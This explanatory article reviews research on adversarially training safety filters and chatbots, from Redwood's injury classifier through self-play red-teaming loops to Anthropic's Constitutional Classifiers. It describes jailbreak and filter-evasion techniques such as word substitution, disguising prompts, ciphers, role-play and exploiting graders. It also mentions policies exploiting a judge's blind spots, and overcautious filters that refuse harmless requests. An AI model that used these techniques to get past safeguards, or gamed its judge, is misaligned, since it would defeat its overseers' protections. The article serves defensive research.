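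Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a system with no detectable failures. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes its attempt, in which a generator reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. A classifier then reads all four and blocks the new sentence if it introduces an injury or makes an existing one worse. If the classifier blocks a sentence, the generator writes another, up to 100 times.

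In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler described injuries as a stand-in for some catastrophic behaviour of a future AI system. Contractors without special training can recognise an injury, but no simple program can, so the task has the same labelling problem as a real filter. The researchers counted as an injury anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, on the most natural reading of the text, including illness and death.

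They collected training data from four sources. A snippet here is a three-sentence prompt together with its completion.

| Source | Snippets | Labelled injurious | How the researchers obtained them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 166,210 | 10% | Fan fiction passages selected for likely violence, with completions by the generator |
| Manual attacks | 1,492 | 46% | Contractors wrote snippets they considered injurious and the classifier scored below 0.05 |
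| Paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | The language model GPT-3 reworded the manual attacks, and the researchers kept versions that got past the classifier |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% | Contractors edited injurious snippets with the help of software |

Labellers had to judge every snippet because the writers' intended labels were often wrong. The writers of the manual attacks meant all of them to be injurious, but the labellers agreed in fewer than half of the cases. For the paraphrases, copying the writer's intended label would have been wrong for about four in five.

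The software for the rewrites did part of what an automatic text attack does. It used the gradient to highlight the words to which the score was most sensitive. When a contractor clicked on a word, the software listed plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. The contractor chose among them and made sure that the text still described the injury. An informal test with one contractor suggested that the tool made attacks ten times faster. In a larger comparison, reported in the conference version of Ziegler and colleagues' paper, a successful attack took 20 minutes without the tool and 13 minutes with it.

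The researchers then trained four classifiers. The baseline was trained only on stories, and each of the others added one more source, in the order of the table. The researchers removed one story snippet for each attack they added, so every classifier was trained on 166,210 snippets. Any difference between the classifiers therefore comes from the kind of data and not the amount.

### A strict threshold did most of the work

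To choose a threshold, Ziegler and colleagues asked contractors to compare filtered completions with unfiltered ones. If filtering did not reduce quality, the contractors would prefer the filtered completion half the time. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that this share was above 48%. That threshold was about 0.002, so the system blocked any sentence that the classifier rated more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious.

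At that setting, the classifiers blocked roughly a quarter of harmless completions. A chatbot that blocked a quarter of harmless questions would be unusable, because those users would get no answer. In the story system, the generator writes another sentence when one is blocked, and contractors rated the result almost as highly as unfiltered text. Ziegler and colleagues warn that other tasks may not allow such a strict threshold.

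On a fresh test set of 100,033 snippets drawn from ordinary stories, 2,447 of the generator's unfiltered completions (2.4%) were injurious, and the baseline classifier missed two of them. It accepted about 70,000 completions, so about 0.003% of those it accepted were injurious. This estimate could be biased because the system produces a sentence for almost every prompt, but prompts on which the classifier blocks nearly everything rarely appear among accepted test snippets. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each snippet in inverse proportion to how often the classifier accepts completions of its prompt. The estimate was still 0.003%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.007%.

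The three classifiers trained on attacks missed three, two and two of the same 2,447 snippets. These counts are too small to separate a real difference from chance, and very low failure rates are hard to measure in general. The baseline and these three classifiers together missed four different snippets, only one of which the researchers considered clearly injurious. Adversarial training also did not visibly hurt performance on ordinary stories, where the final classifier blocked 24.5% of harmless completions and the baseline blocked 25.5%.

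Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to attack the classifier successfully. With the tool, the average time rose from 13 minutes for the baseline to 26 minutes for the final classifier. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44, with a 95% interval of 31 to 67. This is a real improvement, but the final classifier is still far from never failing, since a contractor with the tool could beat it in under half an hour on average.

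### Were the remaining failures new or old?

Retraining can fix a classifier's errors or just move them to other inputs. To find out which had happened, Ziegler and colleagues had contractors attack all four classifiers with the tool, grouped the successful attacks by target classifier, and ran every classifier on every group.

Each classifier missed every attack in its own set, because the tool accepted only snippets that got past that classifier. Later classifiers missed fewer of the attacks aimed at an earlier one, and the final classifier was robust to them. The three earlier classifiers missed nearly all of the attacks aimed at the final one.

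The baseline classifier also missed most of the snippets that contractors wrote to fool the final classifier. This suggests that the final classifier's remaining errors had been there from the start and that training had not yet reached them. If training on attacks had taught it a new mistake, such as treating any scene with a doctor in it as safe, contractors would have found and exploited that mistake, and the baseline would have caught many of their snippets. The result is encouraging for the method, since a loop that removes old errors without adding new ones should eventually make progress. But the test can only detect errors that contractors looked for, and they were all using the same tool and trying to get injuries past the filter.

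### Borderline cases

The contractors had instructions to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious. The easiest way to do this was to make the injury vague. By the end of the project, many of the snippets that labellers accepted as injurious were borderline. One typical snippet only hinted, through a remark in the dialogue, that someone had killed another person the day before.

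One researcher rated ten attacks on each of the four classifiers for how plainly and severely someone got hurt, without knowing which classifier each one had targeted. Attacks on the classifiers with more adversarial training scored somewhat lower. The worst of the ten against the baseline mentioned the loss of a hand, while the worst against the final classifier implied that a character's father had died.

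This could be a sign of progress if unclear cases were the only ones still getting through. But it was at least partly a result of how the contractors worked, because members of the research team used the same tool to get much more direct injuries past the classifier. After the paper came out, one of them spent about 40 minutes on a completion in which a character dies suddenly and gruesomely. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, which was low enough to pass.

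### Redwood's reassessment

Four months after announcing the results, the team published a more critical account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, 2022). The team admitted that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive in tone. The system still produced text describing injuries on randomly chosen prompts, adversarial training had not lowered that rate, and glaring failures remained. Ziegler did not take the project as proof that the method can't work, because the team had made choices that could explain the weak results.

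One problem was the choice of training examples. The classifier had never trained on examples as blatant as the one the team member wrote, so it unsurprisingly still missed them. Ziegler suggested paying contractors to write the most blatant description of an injury they could get past the classifier.

The team also replaced the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, and many contractors found a simple trick and repeated it. If the team had collected attacks in many small batches and replaced the classifier after each, the tricks would have stopped working and the contractors would have had to find other attacks. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. A classifier can learn to flag odd, heavily edited prose without getting better at spotting injuries in normal prose.

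The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters, and seems to have learned little from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it classed more than 99% of the held-out rewrites as harmless, although labellers had marked 67% of them as injurious. This is consistent with the doubling of attack time, because at a very strict threshold even a slight rise in scores blocks more snippets.

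Ziegler's last criticism was about the task. A weak model can let an injury through because it doesn't understand the passage. Using a bigger model would fix that, but researchers would learn nothing about AI systems that misbehave on purpose. He would have preferred a task in which only a capable model can do harm. For example, the team could have counted only vivid descriptions of injury as failures and trained the generator itself not to write them. A generator too weak to write such descriptions would then almost never fail.

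### One round or twenty?

There was already evidence from other tasks on whether more rounds would help. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on a single round, in which 741 crowdworkers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. Workers were randomly assigned to try to fool BERT, try to fool another model called ELECTRA, or write ordinary questions with no model present. Those in the first two groups earned an extra 15 cents for each question the model got wrong.

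Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets. For example, a RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT beat one trained on ordinary questions by 6 to 9 points on three such sets. But on 12 ordinary question sets from other sources, adversarial training data usually made models worse. Workers were assigned at random, so differences between them can't explain the result.

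Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* because they suspected that one to three were too few. To make this feasible, they limited the task to true-or-false statements about ten paragraphs from old books. One group of workers wrote statements without a model to fool. A second group tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements a round. Three members of the team and five outside researchers wrote a separate test of about 1,000 statements without using a model.

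For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements produced the most accurate classifier. After that, adding more of them helped little, and the adversarial data produced better classifiers. After 20 rounds, the classifier trained on attacks against the changing model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, and the one trained on attacks against the unchanging model was in between. The best classifier's accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. The people attacking the changing model had written longer and more varied statements, with fewer superficial clues to the right answer. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues judged that a smaller number of them was still better value.

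This supports Ziegler's advice to update the model often and fits with Kaushik's poor result after one round. But the gains did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On two test sets from other sources, all three classifiers did about as well as the model they started from. Wallace and colleagues could cover ten paragraphs thoroughly in 20 rounds, but the messages that reach a safety filter can be about anything.

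### Imitating human attackers

Human attacks are slow and expensive to collect. The experiment by Kaushik and colleagues took seven months and cost about $50,000, including pilot studies. To get more out of a single round of human attacks, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, trained a language model to imitate them.

Sinha and colleagues took the first-round attacks from *Adversarial NLI* and trained T5, a language model about as capable as the BERT classifier, to write similar statements for a given passage and target answer. In a refined version, called imitation plus controlled exploration, a very small classifier also steers T5 towards the target answer as it writes each word. The resulting statements often recombine phrases from existing attacks. They then added the generated statements to BERT's training data and tested BERT on rounds 2 and 3,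 which it had not been trained on.

For comparison, they also generated attacks with three methods that don't learn from human attackers. Two of these, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, replace important words with similar ones. The third is a GAN adapted to text.

| Added to BERT's training on round 1 | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
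| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| GAN | 26.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Imitation plus controlled exploration | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Without extra data, BERT was no better than guessing on the later rounds. Training on imitations of human attacks raised its accuracy to between 39% and 43%. The refined version reached 43.4% on round 2, close to the 45.2% that Nie and colleagues got by training BERT on the real attacks from that round. The 43.4% is an average of three runs with a standard error of 2.9 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Training on attacks that did not resemble human ones lowered accuracy on rounds 1 and 2 and made little difference on round 3, where accuracy was already below chance.

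The usual measures of an attack method did not reliably predict whether training on its examples would help. TextFooler's attacks fooled the original BERT 96% of the time, more than any other set, but training on them did harm. In a check of 100 examples from each method, 51% of TextFooler's had the right label, compared with 39% for direct imitation and 78% for the refined version. Direct imitation helped even though most of its labels were wrong, and Sinha and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

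The method still needs many human attacks. Training T5 on 100 or 200 of them did not help on later rounds, and clear gains began at about 1,000. The method was also less successful on hate speech, where Sinha and colleagues measured the chance that the classifier scores a random hateful message above a random harmless one. On the round that the generator had learned from, this chance rose from 0.76 to 0.84 with direct imitation. On the next two rounds, it rose by only 0.02 with the refined version, about the size of the standard error, and fell by 0.01 with direct imitation. Accuracy on ordinary inference benchmarks also fell.

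People had written all the test attacks years earlier, against other models. Sinha and colleagues did not have anyone attack the improved classifiers, so it is unknown whether human attackers would have needed longer to beat them.

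## Can a language model play the attacker?

People are too slow to attack a classifier after every update, but a language model can write thousands of attacks in a few hours. Sinha and colleagues used such a generator to improve classifiers, but did not use it to attack the improved versions. In newer work, a language model attacks the current classifier, the classifier learns from the attacks, and the attacker adapts in turn. This makes classifiers and chatbots much harder to fool with the kinds of attack the loop produces, but attackers from outside it still often succeed.

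### The loop, step by step

Most automated versions repeat the same six steps:

1. Propose. The developers give the attacker a message with a known label and ask for a new version that the classifier will get wrong. The attacker needs the skill to do this and must be willing, since many chatbots refuse to write such texts.
2. Check the label. A separate model compares the new version with the original and discards it if the request has changed. Without this check, the classifier learns from wrong labels.
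3. Score. The current classifier scores the new version. If it gets the label right, the attacker tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. With too few attempts the attacker is weak, and with an old copy of the classifier it finds errors that training has already fixed.
4. Store. The program saves the attacks with their labels. It has to remove near-copies, so that one trick doesn't fill the training data, and keep attacks from earlier rounds, so that the classifier doesn't forget them.
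5. Retrain. The developers train the classifier on the attacks together with ordinary messages, and with harmless messages that the attacker has rewritten in the same way as the harmful ones.
6. Repeat. The attacker starts again on the updated classifier. The developers need some other test to decide when to stop, because a falling success rate may only mean that the attacker has run out of ideas.

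### A detector of machine-written text

In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the loop to train GREATER, a detector that decides whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The label is easy to keep because changing a few words in a machine-written text doesn't make a person its author. The attacker edits only machine-written texts. It can query the detector and see its verdicts, but not its weights.

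It therefore works with a second, openly available model that it can look inside. This model estimates how much each word contributes to the verdict, and the attacker shifts the embeddings of the most important words, much as in continuous adversarial training. It then turns each shifted embedding back into a real word of the same part of speech, which continuous training doesn't do. It swaps in the new words one at a time until the detector labels the text "human", then restores any original word that it didn't need to change.

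At each training step, Li and colleagues updated the attacker and then trained the detector on both the original and the edited texts. The attacker starts weak and improves, so the detector meets easy examples before hard ones. They compared the result with the same detector after ordinary training:

| Attack | Success after ordinary training | Success after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of editing or prompting that ignore the detector's verdicts | 33.8% | 1.8% |
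| Five published adversarial attacks | 60.1% | 5.7% |
| The attacker from the training loop | 96.6% | 46.1% |

*Iron Sharpens Iron* reports that its detector lowers the attack success rate by only 0.67 points compared with the best earlier defence. This understates the improvement, because the earlier defence was tested on only some of the attacks. Those attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time against the earlier defence and 1.8% of the time against the new detector. Among the earlier defences tested on every attack, the best had an average attack success rate of 15.7%, compared with 5.5% for the new detector.

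The training did not include any of the attacks in the top two rows. The five published ones all replace words, as the training attacker does, so defending against them successfully is not very surprising. Paraphrasing is a better test, and its success rate fell from 70.6% to 3.5%. By comparison, a detector trained on paraphrased texts missed 6.3% of paraphrases but 59.7% of the texts in a test with typos.

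The bottom row is less encouraging. The attacker used in training still succeeded almost half the time, although it needed an average of 191 queries per text instead of 63. The attack success rate counts only machine-written texts, so a detector could lower it by labeling more human-written texts as machine-written, and the table would not show those errors.

### A safety filter that sees disguised harmless prompts

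When an attacker rewrites prompts to train a safety filter, the rewrites need a check that their correct labels haven't changed. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from Qwen3Guard, an open filter with 8 billion parameters, and trained it for 20 rounds to label user prompts "safe" or "unsafe". In each round, an attacker disguised prompts using a growing list of rewriting strategies, with up to 20 attempts per prompt. It kept the first version that the filter misclassified, or its last attempt if there was none. A larger language model then dropped any disguised prompt whose task or correct label had changed.

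The attacker disguised harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. If only harmful prompts came in disguise, the filter could learn that role-play or odd formatting means harm, and it would block a novelist along with the attacker. The training loss adds up the errors on both versions of each prompt:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(G_\theta(\tilde{x}),\,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(G_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

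Here $x$ is the plain prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is the disguised one, $y$ is the label they share, and $G_\theta$ is the filter. The loss $\ell$ is the usual one, the negative natural log of the probability the filter gives the correct label. The second term keeps the filter accurate on plain prompts. Qi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, so both terms have equal weight.

Suppose a filter gives every disguised prompt a 10% probability of being harmful. Its loss is 2.30 on a disguised harmful prompt and 0.11 on a disguised harmless one. If it takes the shortcut and gives every disguised prompt a 90% probability, the two losses swap. Each round contained 225 disguised harmless prompts and only 25 disguised harmful ones, along with the plain version of each, so the shortcut would raise the average loss on disguised prompts from about 0.33 to 2.08. The filter has to classify prompts by their intent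 instead.

The finished filter caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks, compared with 84.7% for the filter it started from and 89.0% for the best competing filter. It passed nearly 100% of harmless prompts on six standard question sets, but these cover topics like school science and arithmetic, which hardly look dangerous. On two sets designed to catch overcautious filters, it passed 97.6% and 80.0%, still the best of the filters tested.

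Without the disguised harmless prompts in training, the pass rate on the harder of these sets fell from 80.0% to 59.0%, and on questions about everyday physical tasks from 98.8% to 81.5%. With no harmless prompts in training, the rates fell to 25.0% and 58.2%. The filters in these tests caught slightly more harmful prompts, but only because they blocked more prompts of every kind.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the attacker has to keep changing. They gave every variant the same number of training examples and the same attack budget:

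| Source of the training attacks | Average recall on harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| Fixed set that the final attacker wrote in advance | 89.6% |
| Live attacks with 100 fixed strategies | 90.3% |
| Live attacks with 200 fixed strategies | 92.5% |
| Live attacks with a growing list that ignores the filter's verdicts | 91.7% |
| Full loop | 95.0% |

The fixed set gave the worst result even though it came from the strongest attacker, which supports generating attacks against the current model. To test unfamiliar attacks, the researchers held back whole families of strategies and used them to write a fixed set of test prompts. The share of these prompts that got past the filter fell from 54% early in training to 26% at the end. That is a large improvement, but the 26% got through without anyone adapting them to the filter.

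*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) describes a loop for safety filters that predates *DARWIN*. A generator writes training data in several languages and learns from the samples that the classifier gets wrong. The paper treats the loop as a two-player game and analyses the point at which the game would end. Researchers who train chatbots have taken this idea much further.

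### When the chatbot is the defender

A chatbot can also learn to resist attacks without a separate filter. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one chatbot plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to hide its purpose, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious. The defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A fixed judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded outputs more likely.

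Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, used two separate models, arguing that opposite goals pull a single set of weights in conflicting directions. An ordinary chatbot often refused to play the attacker, so they first trained it on 8,800 harmful requests in 20 styles of rewriting, along with rewritten harmless requests. Then they trained the defender and the attacker in turn, switching every 15 steps. The defender earned these rewards:

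| Original request | Defender's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1.5 |
| Harmful | Safe answer that is not a refusal | +0.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +1.5 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +0.5 |

The attacker gets the opposite of the defender's reward, plus a small bonus for following the required format. It therefore gains by provoking either a needless refusal or a harmful answer.

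An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, gives an idea of what the moving attacker adds. Qwen3Guard, which had also given the rewards, was the judge.

| Training | Harmful answers to disguised harmful prompts | Disguised harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Attacker that never changes | 12.7% | 91.6% |
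| Attacker that adapts | 19.8% | 96.8% |

The chatbot trained against the adapting attacker wasn't the safest by this measure, but it had the advantage of still answering harmless prompts, much like the filter trained on disguised harmless ones.

Liu and colleagues found that self-play, in which the attacker changes during training, made the defender safer than training on a fixed set of attacks did. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the rate of harmful answers to disguised prompts fell from 74.2% to 37.2% with self-play and to 50.5% with the fixed set. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations. The gain from self-play was smaller against an attacker that spreads a request over several turns, which succeeded on 66% of requests, down from 76%.

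### The equilibrium theorem

Both groups prove that a defender would be safe if the game reached an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues use the Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. In their simplified game, an unsafe answer earns the defender −1, a refusal earns 0, and any other safe answer earns 0 or more. The attacker tries to lower the defender's average score and the defender tries to raise it:

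$$\min_{A}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(p,a)\big],$$

where $A$ and $D$ are the strategies of attacker and defender, $p$ is a prompt that the attacker sends, $a$ the defender's answer to it, and $r$ the judge's score. The theorem says that at a Nash equilibrium, $r \ge 0$ for every possible prompt, which means that every answer is safe. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt gets an unsafe answer.
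2. The attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would always score −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well as that, so the defender's average score at equilibrium is −1.
3. The defender could refuse everything and score 0. It could therefore do better by changing only its own strategy, so this was not an equilibrium.

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, and Wen and colleagues point out that the theorem then guarantees safety only on average. Suppose the defender answers a certain prompt safely three times out of four, scoring +0.5 each time, and unsafely the fourth time, scoring −1. Its average score is +0.125. If the attacker has another prompt on which the defender can average at most 0, the attacker has no reason to send this one, and the defender has no reason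 to improve its answers to it. The game is at equilibrium even though one in four answers to the first prompt is unsafe.

Wen and colleagues close this gap with a stricter condition, the subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give the best possible answer to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. They assume that each prompt has a fallback answer, such as a refusal, that scores at least 0. The best defender's answers must score at least as high as the fallback, so they are all safe. The proof is sound, but it doesn't involve the attacker. It mostly spells out what "best answer to every prompt" means, and it gives no reason to think that training against an attacker will produce such a defender.

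### Does training get there?

Liu and colleagues say that their theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. The rewards they use in training also include terms for format and for keeping the request's intent, which the theorem covers only approximately. Wen and colleagues say that finding the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, and they approximate it by alternating between the two players.

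*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) proves that its version of the game has exactly one equilibrium, but the proof assumes a "tabular" model, which stores a separate probability for every answer to every prompt. A real chatbot can't do this, and training it on one prompt changes its answers to others. Its training also covers only the prompts that its attacker sends, while the theorem covers all prompts.

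Wen and colleagues ran attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages, using 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved early on, the defender caught up, and the results levelled off, which they interpret as an equilibrium. But the results would also level off if this attacker had stopped finding new attacks. When Qi and colleagues ran their own, newer attacker against four released defenders from *MAGIC* and a similar training loop, it succeeded in 92% to 100% of cases.

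The defender can also stop improving while many attacks still succeed. *FORK* (2026) reports a similar cross-test for a guardrail whose attackers get five attempts and learn from each refusal. The guardrail improved mainly in the early rounds. After that, average attack success stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%, and each new attacker still did a few percentage points better against the current guardrail. The tests used the training tasks, so attack success on new tasks could well be higher.

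Even a true equilibrium would guarantee safety only by the judge's standard, because "safe" in the theorem means that the judge gives a score of 0 or more. If the judge mistakes some harmful answers for safe ones, a defender at equilibrium may still give those answers. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) argues that fixed evaluators can't keep models reliably safe over the long term, and it trains the evaluator along with the attacker and the defender.

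The results in *MAGIC* suggest that the choice of judge matters a lot. On plain requests from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 25.0% to 1.9% after training when Qwen3Guard was the judge. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, it fell from 25.6% to 13.4%. The version of the chatbot trained with Self-RedTeam, which had learned from a different judge, also had a much lower rate under Qwen3Guard (4.7%) than under GPT-4o (19.4%). The test software differed too, so the judges may not explain the whole gap.

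Liu and colleagues found that chatbots trained with Qwen3Guard as the judge also improved when WildGuard, a judge from another developer, marked their answers, and that attacks with other judges succeeded less often. This makes it unlikely that the chatbots only learned the quirks of one judge. But several judges may share blind spots that the policy can learn to exploit, a problem that affects every grader used for training.

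### Attackers that repeat themselves

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning tends to use fewer and fewer strategies, which researchers call mode collapse. Suppose an attacker has three strategies that succeed 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, and uses them equally often at first. Each update multiplies a strategy's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. After ten updates, the shares are about 85%, 14% and 1%. The attacker now seldom tries the other two strategies, though they still work nearly as well. As *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) explains, the defender then has a narrower range of failures to learn from.

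When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a chatbot that never changed, by the end 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, out of 35 known ones. Only about 60% of its rewritten requests kept the original's label, so many of the attacks would have been poor training data anyway. When the chatbot was trained too, the attacker stopped gaining from a tactic once the chatbot had learned to resist it. No tactic then made up more than 30% of the attacks, and the effective number of tactics, a count that gives little weight to rare ones, rose from 1.9 to 4.6.

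Updating the defender may only delay the narrowing of an attacker's strategies. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) compared attackers that faced changing and unchanging defenders. Attacks narrowed later when the defender changed, but the two groups had converged by the 24th iteration. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a large self-play system whose attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies in early experiments with a single defender. Training against several different defenders at once produced more varied attacks, since a trick that beats one model may fail on another.

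Other researchers change the attacker's goal. Some reward it for attacks that differ from its past ones, and *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) puts diversity constraints on the attacker. Quality-diversity search keeps the best attack in each of many categories, so a strong attack in one category can't replace a weaker one in another. Qi and colleagues keep their strategies in a written list outside the attacker's weights, so further training can't erase them, and reject any new strategy that is too similar to one on the list.

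Wen and colleagues object that variety alone is a poor measure of an attacker's strength, since a hundred different attacks that all fail teach the defender almost nothing. They prefer to measure how often the attacker beats defenders from different stages of training. But an attacker with one very good trick can score well on that measure until the defender learns the trick. A developer therefore has to track both success and variety, and count only attacks whose original label is still correct.

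## How do deployed safety filters use the loop?

Companies that filter messages from millions of users have to worry more than research teams do about false positives and running costs, because each false positive leaves someone without an answer and each message takes computing time. They therefore run a slower version of the loop, in which the strongest attackers are paid outsiders.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published the most detailed account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. It concentrates on universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on the vast majority of questions in a field. A novice who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need correct, detailed answers to many questions in a row, so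 a filter that occasionally lets an answer through can still be useful.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a 50-step process. They assume that a novice with an unguarded model gets each step right 95% of the time. With the filter, the novice gets full answers for 60% of the steps and half-detailed answers, which work half the time, for the rest. This lowers the success rate per step to 77%, and the chance of finishing all 50 steps falls by a factor of tens of thousands. The calculation is only illustrative because it assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake by asking again.

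### From written rules to training data

Sharma and colleagues had first tried to train chatbots on attacks that had worked, but the improvement did not reliably carry over, for example from text to code. They then built separate classifiers, one that reads the prompt and one that reads the answer:

1. They write a list of rules, called a constitution. Half of it describes forbidden content, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and half describes permitted content, such as school chemistry.
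2. A language model without safety training writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals.
3. Programs and language models translate and paraphrase these texts, put them into the style of known jailbreaks, and combine several such changes.
4. In automated red teaming (attacking a system in order to test it), a language model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, some of them spread over a long conversation.
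5. The researchers train the classifiers on all of this, together with a pool of harmless texts.
6. People attack the system. The researchers then change the rules, generate new data and retrain.

Each text's label comes from the rules, because the text starts out in a category that they either forbid or permit. But rewriting the text can make its label wrong, and Sharma and colleagues warn that poor attacks in the training data may make the classifier worse. They recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from an unguarded model.

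The automated attacker uses known techniques and doesn't look for the current classifier's errors, so step 4 is closer to adding variety than to an inner search. People search for those errors in step 6, which the developers run far less often than step 4.

Without harmless training data, a classifier could learn to treat all chemistry as forbidden. Sharma and colleagues found that leaving out the rules describing permitted content also made the system less robust. A likely reason is that a classifier that gives harmless chemistry questions high scores needs a higher threshold to limit refusals, and the higher threshold lets more attacks through.

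### Scoring an answer while the chatbot writes it

Users watch Claude's answer appear word by word, so a filter that waited for the end would either delay every answer or act too late. The output classifier gives a new score after each token and stops the answer once a score passes the threshold. Each training text has only one label, which covers the whole text, so the classifier learns to predict that label from every beginning of the text:

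$$L = \lambda\,L_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(p_t,\,y)$$

Here $p_t$ is the score after $t$ of the $T$ tokens, $y$ is the label and $\ell$ is the log loss. The first term continues to train the classifier to predict the next token, which helps prevent overfitting.

If the first five tokens score 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the filter stops the answer at the third token, whatever the later scores are. The highest score so far (0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7) therefore describes the filter's behaviour better than the current score. But if the classifier trains only on the highest score, it learns from just one token at a time, and training can become unstable. Sharma and colleagues started with the current score and shifted gradually to the highest one, completing the change three quarters of the way through training.

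They also tested whether the filter stops answers early enough. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, but in 1.17% of attempts it let harmful information through before stopping the answer.

### The prototype and its 44% refusal rate

For the first large human test, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. It chose 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues count 183 active participants and estimate, partly from the participants' own reports, that they spent 4,720 hours on attacks (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

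None of the 113 jailbreak reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. Counting only answers about as detailed as the unguarded model's, the most successful person got six across all of their reports. One report had seemed fully successful, but the researchers then found a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

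The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. That is far too much for a chatbot, which can't replace a blocked question the way Redwood's system replaced a blocked sentence. The test therefore shows only that a very strict filter can withstand thousands of hours of attack.

The grader was also a weak point. It was a language model that compared each answer with a list of details that unguarded models usually give. Most of the best-scoring reports exploited the grader by making the question sound harmless or by getting very long answers that mentioned many of the listed details by chance. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

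The later version used a smaller model for the classifiers, many more rules about permitted content and a wider range of rewriting. The researchers set the thresholds to block as many of their own jailbreaks as possible within fixed limits on refusals. In an automated test about chemical weapons, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased compute by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) calls the increase in refusals not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable among chemistry questions. The attacks came from the researchers' own generator, so the test could not show how people would adapt to the new filter.

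### The public challenge

Anthropic put a demonstration version online from 3 to 10 February 2025 and invited anyone to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts them as four teams, who shared $55,000.

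The successful methods included disguising answers with ciphers, role-play and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones. Some of these methods worked even though they resemble changes that the developers had made to their own training data.

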